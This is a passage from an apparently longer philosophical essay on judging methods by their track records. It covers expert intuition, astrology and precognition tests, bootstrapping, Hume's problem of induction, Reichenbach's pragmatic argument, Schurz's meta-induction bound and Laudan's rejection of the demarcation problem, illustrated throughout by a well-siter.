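Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein published their article in 2009, after several years of trying to find out where they disagreed. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that confident judgements are often wrong. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options. Both accepted the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation calls up a pattern from memory, and the pattern supplies the answer, although the person may not know what the cue was.

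On this view, people can develop skilled intuition only if their surroundings contain reliable cues to what will happen and they have an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied neonatal intensive care nurses who could tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. The nurses could not at first say how they knew. When the researchers took them through particular incidents in detail, the nurses listed a range of cues. Some of these had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the list, and it became the basis of a training programme.

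The nurses could have learned this because an infection changes a baby's body in fairly regular ways, a nurse sees many babies, and a blood test soon shows whether she was right. But remembered incidents are weaker evidence than Burgess's count of parolees. Kahneman and Klein say that researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by their colleagues' opinion of them. Kahneman and Klein also give no figure for how often the nurses were alarmed about a healthy baby.

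Stock picking fails the first condition. If public information showed that a share was about to rise, other investors would already have bought it and pushed up the price, so there is little left for a stock picker to recognize by intuition. The feedback is also misleading. If a thousand traders had no skill and each had an even chance of beating the market in a given year, about 31 of them would beat it five years running. They would remember five good decisions, and it would be hard to persuade them that they were lucky. An analyst may be good at judging whether a company will sell its products without being good at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks but not at others that feel much the same.

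Feeling certain doesn't help people tell accurate intuitions from inaccurate ones. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Reports from the training school showed that his predictions were nearly worthless, but he still felt just as sure about the next candidate.

One example is awkward for anyone who would judge a method only by how often it is right. An early twentieth-century physician often had an intuition that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He would feel the patient's tongue to check, and the patient would often fall ill. His method was excellent by a simple count of correct predictions, but he was causing the disease himself because he did not wash his hands between patients.

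The well-siter may meet the first condition, since plants and the shape of the ground can be signs of water. She probably fails the second. Digging gives a clear answer within weeks, but her neighbours talk mostly about the wet holes, and nobody digs where she walked past, so she never learns what she missed. Farmers could work this out before counting anything, and it would give them some reason to trust or distrust her, though not a strong one, because people often learn how predictable something is only by seeing whether anyone can predict it. Kahneman and Klein admit that this happened with long-range political forecasts. Nobody could be sure that experts would do no better than newspaper readers until Philip Tetlock tested them, though superforecasters have since done well on shorter-range questions.

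### Astrologers

Astrologers work from tables and rules, but many say that a good reading depends on intuition. Dean and Kelly (2003), in *Is Astrology Relevant to Consciousness and Psi?*, report that these astrologers treat the birth chart rather like a crystal ball. Astrologers get plenty of practice and feedback, since clients often tell them that a reading was accurate. But people tend to accept vague, general descriptions of character as accurate descriptions of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. An astrologer can therefore receive praise for decades without learning whether the positions of the planets had any bearing on the accuracy of the readings.

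In *A double-blind test of astrology* (1985), published in Nature, the physicist Shawn Carlson tested astrologers without relying on their clients' praise. He used well-regarded astrologers, adopted their suggestions about the design and got their approval before he began, as NZ Skeptics' *Some Recent Publications* (1986) notes. In the main part, 28 astrologers received birth charts, each with three personality profiles from a standard questionnaire, one of which belonged to the person whose chart it was. Random guesses would be correct a third of the time, and the astrologers expected to be correct at least half the time. They ranked the correct profile first for 40 of 116 charts, or 34 per cent.

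In the other part, volunteers tried to pick their own chart reading from three and did no better than chance. Carlson did not count this against the astrologers, because the volunteers could not reliably recognize their own questionnaire profiles either.

Defenders of astrology have objected to the study ever since. McRitchie (2010), in *Support for astrology from the 1985 Carlson double-blind study*, accuses Carlson of skewing the design, ignoring his own stated criteria and dividing up the data in irrelevant ways. The psychologist Suitbert Ertel made the most specific criticism in *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests* (2009). He pointed out that Carlson had neglected sample size and had analysed parts of the data without testing the whole. The astrologers had also ranked the correct profile second 46 times and last 30 times. They ranked it first or second 86 times, compared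 with about 77 expected by chance. A result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in eighteen. Ertel found a similar small advantage in the astrologers' ratings of how well each profile fitted.

Ertel was right that Carlson's test could have missed a small effect. If astrologers were right half the time, fewer than one test in a thousand would produce a score of 40 or fewer out of 116, but if they were right 40 per cent of the time, about one in eight would. So Carlson severely tested the astrologers' own claim and it failed, but he did not rule out a slight ability. Ertel's case for such an ability is still weak. He chose his way of counting 24 years after the results were known, and the ratings came from the same astrologers looking at the same charts, so they are a poor substitute for a second experiment.

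Astrology's defenders needed a second experiment, and others ran several. McGrew and McFall designed theirs with astrologers, to answer the complaint that a bare questionnaire profile is nothing like a real client. Six astrologers tried to match 23 birth charts with case files that included life histories and photographs. They did no better than chance and did not agree with one another.

In 2024 the organization Clearer Thinking ran a larger test, again after taking advice from astrologers. In each of twelve questions, an astrologer read a long list of facts about a real person and chose that person's birth chart from five. Guessing would give 2.4 right answers on average. The 152 astrologers did no better than that, and none got more than five right, although more than half believed afterwards that they had. Even the most experienced astrologers chose the same chart as one another only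 28 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random choices. This last figure is useful because it doesn't depend on the facts about the people. If astrologers disagree about which chart fits a person, they can't all be detecting the same thing.

### Sensing the future

The astrologers failed a fair test. But in 2011 Daryl Bem, a well-known social psychologist at Cornell University, published nine experiments on precognition, an even less likely kind of intuition, and reported evidence for it.

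In the first experiment, a hundred students looked at two curtains on a screen and chose the one they felt had a picture behind it. The computer picked the correct curtain at random, but only after the student had chosen. When the picture was erotic, students chose correctly 53.1 per cent of the time. Chance alone would produce a result that high in about one experiment in a hundred. With other pictures, they were right about half the time. In a later experiment, students took a memory test and recalled more of the words they would practise afterwards than of the words they would not. Eight of the nine experiments produced statistically significant results, and the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology, one of the leading journals in the field, published all nine together.

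The psychologists Stuart Ritchie, Richard Wiseman and Christopher French soon repeated Bem's last experiment three times and found no effect. The journal that had published Bem declined their paper because it did not publish replications. Jeff Galak and three colleagues ran seven experiments on the memory effect with more than 3,000 people and found an average effect close to zero. Bem answered in 2015 with an analysis of 90 experiments from 33 laboratories, which together showed a small but highly statistically significant effect.

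More experiments of the same kind were unlikely to settle this, because neither side trusted how the other collected and reported its data. The Transparent Psi Project, led by Zoltan Kekecs, therefore asked a panel of believers and doubters to agree in advance on a version of Bem's first experiment. The ten participating laboratories sent every guess to a public archive as it was made, and outside auditors monitored the procedure. The results, published in 2023, showed that people chose the correct curtain in 49.89 per cent of 37,836 guesses. With that many guesses, chance alone would move the result more than half a percentage point from 50 per cent only about one time in twenty, so the study would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as Bem's.

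Bem probably went wrong in ways that were common in psychology at the time. His students saw a different mixture of pictures in the first forty sessions than in the last sixty, and critics suspected that he had chosen some of his comparisons after looking at the data. Choices like these make false positives more likely. A researcher who checks the results at five points during a study, and stops the first time they look significant, will find a nonexistent effect about 14 per cent of the time, when the nominal rate is 5. The rate is higher still if she can also choose among several outcomes. Bem's analysis of 90 experiments could not remove the problem, because averaging selected results does not undo the selection. His methods were ordinary enough that many psychologists began to worry about the rest of their field. In 2015 a large group of them repeated a hundred published studies and got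 a significant result in only 36 per cent.

This is a problem for anyone who requires a method to be tested before it counts as science. Bem had tested his claim many times, by the accepted standards of a good journal, and it had passed. By that requirement, the ability to sense the future was as well established in 2011 as much of social psychology. Angell and Kassirer asked for medicine that had been *adequately* tested, and the adverb is essential. A test is adequate only if a false claim would probably have failed it, and readers can't tell that from the published result alone. They also need to know how many comparisons the researchers could have made, whether they fixed the analysis in advance, and whether other attempts went unpublished.

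Testing is still better than hunches, since people discovered Bem's mistake by testing his claim again, more strictly. The well-siter's neighbours have an easier task than the psychologists, because a hole is either wet or dry, but they could fool themselves in the same way if they stopped digging as soon as she was ahead.

### Calibrating an intuition

The philosopher Robert Cummins argued in a 1998 essay, *Reflection on Reflective Equilibrium*, that people should treat intuition like any other instrument. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, it was reasonable to ask whether they were on the moon or in the telescope. He could answer by pointing the telescope at a distant ship or tower, and then going to look. Calibrating an instrument means comparing its readings with values known in some other way. Cummins's argument against intuition can be set out in three premises:

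1. Nobody should rely on an instrument that no one has calibrated.
2. To calibrate intuition about a subject, people need some independent access to the facts about it.
3. If they have independent access to the facts, they do not need the intuition.

Intuition is therefore either untrustworthy or unnecessary. Cummins was writing about philosophers, who often test a theory of knowledge or meaning against their immediate reactions to invented cases. His argument is worth applying to the well-siter too, because it would give us a quick reason to dismiss her intuition.

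But Galileo's telescope is a counterexample to the third premise. He needed independent access to only some of the things he looked at, such as the tower he could walk to, and he relied on the telescope for the rest, such as the moon. Similarly, a hatchery can check chick sexers' work after a few weeks but wants the answers on the first day. The third premise holds only where people have independent access to every case, in time and at a price they can afford, which they don't have in most practical uses of intuition.

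People can safely generalise from cases they have checked to cases they haven't if they chose the checked cases at random. Suppose the well-siter marks a hundred spots, and the neighbours pick fifty by lot, dig there and find water at forty. They then have good reason to expect water at about four in five of the remaining spots. If they had dug only at the spots she felt surest about, they could have inferred little about the others.

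Next year she visits a valley where the soil is sand, and a lottery among the old spots can't show whether her skill will work there. That depends on what she has been responding to. If it was the rushes, and rushes grow over water in the new valley too, her skill will probably carry over. If nobody knows what it was, the neighbours can only test her again by digging a few holes in the valley. Kahneman and Klein mention several people who went wrong by assuming that a skill would carry over. Auditors who are good with figures such as unpaid bills may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Galileo had the same difficulty, since some of his contemporaries believed that the heavens were made of different stuff from the earth. He could reply that the telescope worked by bending light, and that moonlight bends in glass as lamplight does.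 The well-siter can't give a reply like that until somebody explains her feeling.

Extending a method's record to unchecked cases is safest when they are a random sample of the same kind as the checked ones. It is fairly safe when people know how the method works and can see that the same conditions hold. It isn't safe to extend a record from easy cases to hard ones, or from questions people can answer to questions nobody will ever be able to answer. A person who receives messages from a god about tomorrow's weather and the afterlife might have an excellent record on the weather. That would be a reason to take her seriously, but nobody could tell whether the two kinds of message came from an equally reliable source.

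Cummins's argument is much stronger against the intuitions he had in mind. To calibrate people's reactions to Norman the clairvoyant, philosophers would need cases in which they already knew, without consulting their reactions, whether a person had knowledge, and it is hard to see where they would find such cases. They could at least check whether people agree. *Intuitions Aren't Shared That Way* describes a survey in which a man called Bob thinks his friend Jill drives an American car. She does, but thieves have taken the Buick he remembers, and she has replaced it with a Pontiac. Only 26 per cent of Westerners said that Bob *knows* she drives an American car, compared with 56 per cent of East Asians and 61 per cent of South Asians.

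Hamid Seyedsayamdost repeated the survey and did not find the difference. Meanwhile, one of the post's readers had objected that people might be answering different questions, since "knows" is a vague word. Even if people had agreed, that would not have shown they were right, since clocks all set by the same wrong clock also agree.

### Choosing what to test

Even the studies in which formulas predicted better than experts depended on experts. Burgess took his 21 facts from what experts thought mattered, and Wittman chose her items and weights by judgement. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* mentions several scholars who recommend that people choose which facts to consider and a formula combine them. Grove and Meehl accepted that psychologists get ideas from their patients as well as from statistics, and objected only to leaving the final prediction to someone's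 impression. Similarly, the neonatal nurses' feelings led to a list of signs that other hospitals could check and teach.

Scientists have to choose in this way because they can't test everything. How well they choose also affects how far anyone can trust the results. Suppose researchers test a thousand hypotheses with a procedure that detects a true one 80 per cent of the time and passes a false one 5 per cent of the time.

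| True hypotheses among the 1,000 | True ones that pass | False ones that pass | Share of passes that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 1 | about 1 | about 50 | about 2% |

The procedure is the same in every row. Researchers whose hunches are right half the time can believe nearly everything that passes the test, while those whose hunches are rarely right will publish mostly mistakes. If claims like Bem's belong in the bottom row, his colleagues had good reason to doubt him before they found anything wrong with his experiments. But the same reasoning lets people dismiss any result they dislike by saying it was unlikely to begin with. The Transparent Psi Project addressed this problem by making its test so strict that doubters would have found a positive result hard to dismiss.

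Nobody knows very well how good scientists are at choosing which ideas to pursue. They learn from the ideas they pursue, at least when they publish the failures, but, like the well-siter, they seldom learn whether the ideas they rejected would have worked. A research funder could find out more by funding a few rejected proposals chosen at random and counting how many succeed.

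## How anyone can know that a method works

Somebody would also need a method for judging which of those randomly funded proposals had succeeded. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates raises this difficulty by asking how a wise man who knows a great deal about knowledge in general, but nothing about medicine, could tell a true physician from a false one. He might discover that the physician knows something, but not what kind of thing it is. A fair test would examine what the physician says and does about health and disease. In the passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Socrates and Critias agree that nobody can judge this without knowing medicine, so only a physician can recognize a physician. Studying medicine first doesn't help much, because the student has to choose a teacher, and some of those who teach medicine are quacks.

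Socrates overlooks the difference between judging a treatment and judging its result. A patient who can't say why a drug works can often tell whether his fever has gone. He may not know whether it would have gone without the drug, but he can learn that from a comparison with untreated patients. The commissioners who tested Mesmer did not have to be mesmerists. The result is even easier to judge with a well, since a farmer who can't read a drilling log can see whether there is water at the bottom.

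But the farmer is now relying on his eyes, on his neighbours' notebook and on the assumption that someone who found water last year will keep finding it. Showing that a method works requires a method. Using the same one is circular, and using a different one starts a regress of reasons, because that method must also be shown to work.

### Checking a method against itself

William Alston discussed arguments of that last kind in his 1986 paper *Epistemic Circularity*. An argument for a method's reliability is epistemically circular if nobody could be justified in believing its premises without already relying on that method. For example, a woman might argue that her eyesight is reliable by listing occasions when she seemed to see a cup and there was one. She has not simply assumed her conclusion, since the reliability of her eyesight is not among her premises, but she knows there was a cup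 each time only because she looked.

Alston thought that an argument that uses eyesight to show that eyesight is reliable could still justify its conclusion, if eyesight is in fact reliable. He later conceded that a crystal-ball gazer can argue the same way, so the form of the argument doesn't help anyone choose between eyesight and crystal-ball gazing.

Jonathan Vogel showed how easily a person can build up such a record in *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000). Roxanne believes whatever her petrol gauge reads, though she has never looked into whether it works. When she sees that it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and from this she infers that the gauge was right. After doing this for some weeks, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Because the gauge, her eyes and her reasoning are all in fact reliable, a reliabilist has trouble finding the step that went wrong. Yet she has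 plainly learned nothing about the gauge. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects any theory, not only reliabilism, that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know that the source is reliable.

The well-siter could do the same with a notebook. She walks to a hundred spots, feels that each has water under it, concludes that it does, and ticks off a success without digging. Her score is perfect, but it would have been perfect anyway:

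P(100 ticks | her feeling tracks water) = P(100 ticks | her feeling tracks nothing) = 1

By Mayo's standard for a severe test, this is not a test. A person may also have a strong intuition that her intuitions are trustworthy, but that intuition is untested too. Digging for water is a test because the hole can turn out dry.

Perception is easier to check than the notebook, because one sense can contradict another. A stick half in water looks bent but feels straight. However, an error that affected all the senses consistently would never show up.

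The neighbours could run a weaker check of this kind on the well-siter without digging. They could blindfold her, lead her over the same field on two days and see whether she stops at the same places. If she doesn't, she isn't detecting anything as fixed as groundwater. Even if she does, she might be responding to stones rather than water.

### Induction and Hume's problem

Testing a well-siter on past holes is useful only if past holes are a guide to future ones. Inferring from observed cases to unobserved ones is called induction, and David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can justify it. Briesen's *In Defence of Science* presents this problem as a dilemma. Induction is reliable only if unobserved cases resemble observed ones. We can't establish this by pure reasoning, because a world that changes tomorrow involves no contradiction. We can't establish it from experience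 either, because inferring that nature will stay uniform from its past uniformity is itself an induction.

Some philosophers accept the circular argument for induction, pointing out that it uses induction as a rule but does not include induction's reliability among its premises, which is Alston's distinction again. Wesley Salmon showed that the same kind of argument defends counter-induction, which expects the future to be unlike the past, equally well. Counter-induction has nearly always failed so far, so by its own rule it is about to start working.

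Popper hoped to avoid the problem of induction by denying that science depends on induction. This may suit a physicist who only wants to eliminate false theories, but it is less useful to a farmer who can afford to drill only one well and wants to know whether a well-siter who has passed twenty tests is likely to pass the next.

### Reichenbach's clairvoyant

Hans Reichenbach accepted Hume's argument but thought Hume had asked for too much. In a part of *Experience and Prediction* (1938) reprinted as *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, he describes a physician who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient, but does know that nothing else could. The patient has good reason to have the operation, although nobody has shown that it will work. Reichenbach wanted to show that the same is true of using induction to make predictions.

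He took the aim of induction to be finding the limits of frequencies. The share of wet holes in a district has a limit p if, for any margin around p, however narrow, there comes a point after which the share stays inside it. His rule, now known as the straight rule, is to take the share observed so far as the estimate of the limit. If 600 of the first 1,000 holes are wet, the farmers should expect about six in ten from then on. Briesen reconstructs the argument in three premises:

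1. Either the frequencies of events settle towards limits, or they don't.
2. If they do, the straight rule will find those limits in the long run.
3. If they don't, no method of prediction will succeed.

Induction is therefore never worse than its rivals, and it may be better. The second premise is true almost by definition, because the observed share is what approaches the limit.

Reichenbach said he would be glad to have the help of a clairvoyant who could announce the right frequency long before the data settled down. But the man might be an impostor, so we would have to write down his forecasts and compare them with what happened. If they matched well enough, we would infer by induction that he would go on being right. Induction is therefore both one of the competing methods and the way we judge them. Inductivists can consider any rival method, because if a clairvoyant succeeds, his record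 will show it. Cicero's brother Quintus would have accepted this test, since he believed that the diviners had such a record.

Reichenbach did not claim to have proved that any prediction will come true, and he called induction only the best wager we can make. His argument does not establish even that, for several reasons. It does not say when the observed share will get close to the limit, and after any number of holes the share may still be far from it. Many other rules also reach the same limit. One could add 100/n to the observed share after n holes, which would be absurd after 200 holes but harmless after a million. Reichenbach preferred the straight rule because he thought it carried the smallest risk. Briesen adds that in a world where observed shares approach no limit, suspending judgement would be better than predicting, since it would at least avoid false beliefs. Reichenbach can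 answer only that people have to act, which is true of the farmers but is a practical reason for predicting.

The worst problem is that the third premise is false. Suppose the holes in a district follow no pattern, so that the share of wet ones drifts up and down for ever without approaching a limit, but the well-siter is right about nine in ten of them. Reichenbach replied that her success rate then has a limit, which the straight rule can find. That is correct, but it shows only that farmers can learn by induction to trust *her*. Those who keep extrapolating from the holes themselves will still do much worse than she does. *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* notes that Reichenbach saw this possibility but did not develop it. He never explained how to use a rival's success in one's own predictions.

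### Weighting each method by its past success

Briesen shows that copying whoever was right last time, an obvious way to use a track record, can fail badly. Suppose a geologist is right about only the odd-numbered holes and a well-siter is right about only the even-numbered ones. Each is right half the time, but a farmer who always copies whoever was right about the previous hole is wrong about every hole after the first.

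The philosopher Gerhard Schurz proposed a better way, which he calls meta-induction and presents most fully in his 2019 book *Hume's Problem Solved*. Meta-induction applies induction to the track records of methods. It averages the methods' predictions, giving more weight to the methods that have been more successful. Schurz took the mathematics from machine learning, where researchers study how to combine the advice of several experts without knowing in advance which are good.

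The set-up is a repeated game. In each round, every one of m methods gives a forecast between 0 and 1, and then people observe the outcome. With wells, the outcome is 1 for water and 0 for a dry hole, and a method's loss is the distance between its forecast and the outcome. Someone who forecasts 0.8 and finds water loses 0.2. If Lᵢ is the total loss of method i so far and pᵢ is its next forecast, then

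weight of method i: wᵢ = exp(−η × Lᵢ)

combined forecast = (w₁p₁ + … + wₘpₘ) ÷ (w₁ + … + wₘ)

The number η sets how quickly a method loses influence when it does badly. All the weights are equal at the start because no method has done badly yet.

The main result comes from a 2006 textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025), a paper about bidding, restates it. For losses between 0 and 1, after n rounds,

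total loss of the combined forecast − total loss of the best method ≤ (ln m)/η + nη/8

The proof tracks the sum of the weights, which starts at m and ends at least as large as the best method's own weight, exp(−η × L), where L is that method's total loss. Each round multiplies the sum by at most exp(−η × the combined forecast's loss + η²/8). Large losses by the combined forecast would therefore shrink the sum, but it can't fall below the best method's weight, which limits those losses. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the inequality.

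If people know n beforehand, the best choice is η = √(8 ln m ÷ n). Each term on the right is then √(n ln m ÷ 8), and together they come to √((n/2) ln m), the figure that *MetaCURL* (2024) also gives for this choice. Dividing by n gives the most by which the combined forecast's *average* loss can exceed the best method's:

√(ln m ÷ (2n))

Suppose the farmers plan 1,000 wells and have four ways of judging where to dig: the geologist's logs, the well-siter's feeling, a dowser's rod, and a forecast of one half for every spot. Since ln 4 is about 1.386, the bound is √(1.386 ÷ 2,000), or about 0.026 per well. Over all the wells, the combined forecast can lose at most about 26 points more than whichever of the four turns out best.

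In this case, η is about 0.105. If the geologist is right about nine spots in ten, the well-siter about eight and the dowser about five, the weights after 100 wells look like this.

| Way of judging a spot | Total loss after 100 wells | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Geologist's logs | 10 | 73% |
| Well-siter's feeling | 20 | 25% |
| Dowser's rod | 50 | 1% |
| Always forecasting one half | 50 | 1% |

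If the geologist and the dowser now say a spot is wet and the well-siter says it is dry, the combined forecast is about 0.74. After 500 wells, the geologist has more than 99 per cent of the weight. If the well-siter had been the better judge, the weight would have gone to her instead, without anyone having to explain her feeling.

The proof does not assume that nature is uniform. The bound applies to every possible sequence of wet and dry holes, including one deliberately arranged to mislead the farmers. It also grows slowly with the number of rival methods. With a thousand methods instead of four, it would be about 0.059, so adding dowsers and clairvoyants raises it only slightly.

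### Conditions on the guarantee

The farmers need to dig enough wells for the bound to be useful. With only 20, it would be 0.19 per well, which allows the combined forecast to do much worse than the geologist. This bound also applies only if they know in advance how many wells they will dig. If they don't, they can reduce η as they go along. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) proves that the total excess is then at most √(n ln m), or about 0.037 per well here. The textbook's own bound for that case is 0.053 per well.

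The loss must also be convex, meaning that the loss of an average forecast is never more than the average of the separate losses. The distance between forecast and outcome is convex. But if a farmer has to turn a forecast of 0.74 into a yes in order to dig a well, the guarantee no longer applies. He could instead choose a method at random, using the weights as probabilities. The bound then applies to his expected loss, as long as the presence of water doesn't depend on the draw. Briesen mentions another of Schurz's solutions, which is to have a group of predictors. If a hundred farmers were betting on the spot, about 74 could bet on water and the rest against it.

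The farmers must also learn the outcome at every spot, including those where the combined forecast is for dry ground, and in a real district this condition would be harder to meet. If they skip those spots, they will never find out whether the well-siter was right to recommend one of them. Mathematicians have studied games with results missing in this way, but the guarantees for those games are weaker.

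Finally, the comparison is only with the methods in the game. If all four are useless, the combined forecast will be useless too.

### Rivals nobody can see

Meta-inductivists can use a method only if it is what Schurz calls *accessible*, meaning that they know its forecasts and its record. Norman the clairvoyant tells nobody where he thinks the President is, so his forecasts get no weight. The guarantee holds even if some unknown person does far better than everyone in the game.

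Schurz replies that a method nobody can access is irrelevant to what anyone should do. This is a good defense of someone choosing a method, since nobody can blame the farmers for ignoring a woman they have never heard of, but it doesn't show that her method is bad.

Even an accessible method may make too few predictions for anyone to tell whether it works. John Clendinnen described a clairvoyant who agrees with science nearly all the time but departs from it on two or three occasions and is right. If each of three departures had an even chance of being right, all three would be right by luck one time in eight, so a genuine clairvoyant who stopped there might never be distinguished from a lucky guesser.

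People may also disagree about a method's past record. In the game everyone remembers every round, but most real records come from other people's testimony. Quintus believed the stories of successful omens, while Marcus thought most of them were selected or invented. They could have agreed to weight methods by past success and still have assigned different weights. To settle the disagreement, they would have needed someone to write down the forecasts before the events.

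### No free lunch

Results by the mathematician David Wolpert and others look more damaging. As *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-induction* (2022) explains, if every possible world is equally probable, then all computable prediction methods, including guessing, have the same expected success. For wells, this means treating every sequence of wet and dry holes as equally likely. However many wet holes the farmers have seen, the next is as likely to be dry as wet, and the geologist can expect to do no better than a coin toss.

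This is consistent with the bound, which limits how far the combined forecast can fall behind the best method. If four people guessed independently at 1,000 holes, the luckiest would typically finish about 0.016 above one half. The combined forecast would be within 0.026 of that but would still be no use for finding water.

In *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023), Schurz objects that treating all sequences as equally probable is itself an assumption hostile to induction. Anyone who makes it has already decided that past results are no guide to later ones. Wolpert answers that his point doesn't depend on that assumption, because for any two methods, loosely speaking, as many ways of assigning probabilities favour one as favour the other. Schurz's guarantee holds however the probabilities are assigned. But the guarantee isn't enough to justify expecting success,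 and Wolpert is right that mathematics alone can't supply the rest.

### From past success to future success

The bound covers the whole run of wells, including those nobody has dug yet. The combined forecast will not be far behind whichever method turns out best by the thousandth well, though that may not be the method now in the lead.

Schurz therefore defends ordinary scientific induction in two steps. The first is a mathematical argument that weighting methods by their success is a good policy in any world. The second is the empirical claim that the inductive methods of science have the best record in our world, so the policy favours them. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, observes that Schurz spends less than two pages of a long book on the second step. According to Bakshi, Sterkenburg had already limited the conclusion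 in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* to the claim that people are justified in following induction *now*, which leaves open whether they will be later.

Bakshi thinks even this claims too much. Suppose a method matches the geologist's predictions for the first thousand holes and then gives the opposite ones. After a thousand holes it has the same record and the same weight as he does, and so do countless other methods that diverge from his later. Schurz would exclude such methods as needlessly complex, but Bakshi replies that preferring simple methods assumes something about the world. That seems right, and if so, Schurz has not fully answered Hume. This is no reason to prefer intuition, though, because the same difficulty arises for every record, including a well-siter's. The farmers can manage without a solution, since nobody in the district proposes to contradict the geologist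 from the 1,001st hole onwards, and if someone did, the next few holes would separate their records.

Briesen prefers a simpler repair of Reichenbach's argument that uses no weights. A method counts as reliable if its share of correct predictions settles above some threshold, such as 0.8. If there is a reliable method, anyone who applies the straight rule to its record will find it in the long run, and if there is none, nobody can find one by any means. The soothsayer who refuted Reichenbach's third premise does not refute this version, because her predictions would be one of the reliable methods found. The farmers do something close to this when they count wet holes, and it is much easier to explain to someone who distrusts science. But it doesn't say how long finding a reliable method will take, a problem that Schurz's bound had removed.

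Both approaches judge methods by their past predictions, but scientists don't always wait for a method to build up a record before they use it. Bakshi describes how Marie Curie inferred from a small amount of radium chloride that the compound has the same crystalline form as barium chloride. Her way of predicting had no outstanding record at the time. The philosopher John Norton thinks her inference was good because of what chemists already knew about crystals. Similarly, knowing that the well-siter responds to rushes could justify trusting her in a new valley. But somebody must already have examined the crystals or looked for water under rushes, so there is still a record, though it is of the background knowledge rather than the method.

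### What "available" means

Defenders of the effectiveness definition can accept all this, since keeping a record doesn't make a method any better. But the farmers can't pick out a good method until there is a record of its results or of whatever explains them. Contrary to Socrates, people who aren't physicians can therefore pick out a physician, if someone other than the physician counts the patients who recover.

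Cecil's crystal ball was a problem for the second version of the definition, on which science is the best *available* method, because nobody could have recognized the ball as the better method. Schurz's notion of accessibility gives "available" a more useful sense, in which a method becomes available when people know its forecasts and its results, even if they didn't know beforehand that it works.

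On this reading, the well-siter's untested feeling is not yet science, but the farmers have no reason to exclude it from their forecast. With four methods and equal weights, it would count for a quarter of the forecast at the first hole. *MetaCURL* allows unequal starting weights, so cautious farmers could give her a hundredth instead. If she were much better than the geologist, that would delay the rise in her weight by some dozens of wells. If they gave her no weight, she would never gain any, however many wells she was right about.

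## Whether any single line separates science from the rest

Farmers who weight each forecast by the forecaster's past success don't need to ask whether the geologist or the well-siter is a scientist. Laudan (1983), in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, argued that philosophers don't need to ask either. He thought we need to know which claims have good evidence behind them, and that it then hardly matters whether they are also "scientific".

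### The Arkansas trial and Laudan's argument

In 1981 Arkansas passed a law that gave "creation science" equal time with evolution in the state's public schools. Opponents challenged it in *McLean v. Arkansas Board of Education*, where the philosopher Michael Ruse testified that scientists look for natural laws, use them to explain things, hold their conclusions tentatively and make claims that observation could refute. Judge William Overton relied on this testimony when he ruled in January 1982 that creation science was not science and struck the law down. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the episode prompted Laudan to write his paper.

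Laudan did not want creationism in schools, but he objected that observation could refute the creationists' claims and already had, which made creationism bad science by Ruse's own standard. The claim that the Earth is a few thousand years old, for example, is definite and false. Laudan was right about that, but calling creationism bad science would have been little use to Overton, because the US Constitution forbids states to establish a religion, not to teach bad science.

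In the 1983 paper, Laudan made three demands of any criterion. It must agree with the clear cases, so a definition that excluded chemistry would fail at once. It must mark a difference in how well people can support their claims. Scientists may earn more than other people or know more mathematics, but nobody would draw the line there. And it must give conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, precise enough for us to tell what meets them. His main argument then has two premises:

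1. A criterion of demarcation is worth having only if it meets these demands.
2. The activities we call sciences vary so much that they probably have no feature of method or evidence that all of them share and everything else lacks.

Philosophers should therefore drop the question.

Laudan supported the second premise partly with history. Aristotle required scientists to be certain and to know causes. By that standard, a shipbuilder who knew that sealed wood floats, but not why, was a craftsman rather than a scientist. Until about 1600, most scholars put mathematical astronomers in the same class, because astronomers devised models of the planets' motions and compared them with the sky, which is roughly what a defender of effectiveness would advise. Galileo and Newton stopped requiring causes but still claimed certainty. By the middle of the nineteenth century, most thinkers had accepted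 that any theory might be wrong, so they tried to define science by its method instead, but they could not agree on what that method was. Some said it was induction, while others said the real test of a theory was a surprising prediction that came true.

Laudan also considered the proposal that science is the only source of useful and reliable knowledge, which is close to the effectiveness definition. He answered that carpenters know a mitre joint is stronger than a flush joint, and that we have convincing evidence that Bacon did not write Shakespeare's plays. Both claims have better support than many assumptions in cosmology or psychology. He also repeated the familiar complaint that Popper's criterion admits astrologers and flat-Earthers, and added water diviners.

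His demand for conditions that are both necessary and sufficient is too strong. He said that with only a necessary condition we could never call anything science, and with only a sufficient one we could never call anything unscientific. That is true, but we can use one condition to rule fields out and a different one to rule them in. Suppose every science must let other people check its results, and any field with a long record of surprising, successful predictions is a science. Then private revelation is not a science, and astronomy is. A field that is open to checking but has no such record, like the well-siter's, remains undecided. To rule that creation science is not science, a judge needs only one necessary condition that it fails.

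### Asking about evidence instead

Laudan wanted people to ask when a claim is well confirmed, when a theory is well tested and what progress in knowledge consists of. He wanted to drop the terms "pseudo-science" and "unscientific", calling them "hollow phrases which do only emotive work for us".

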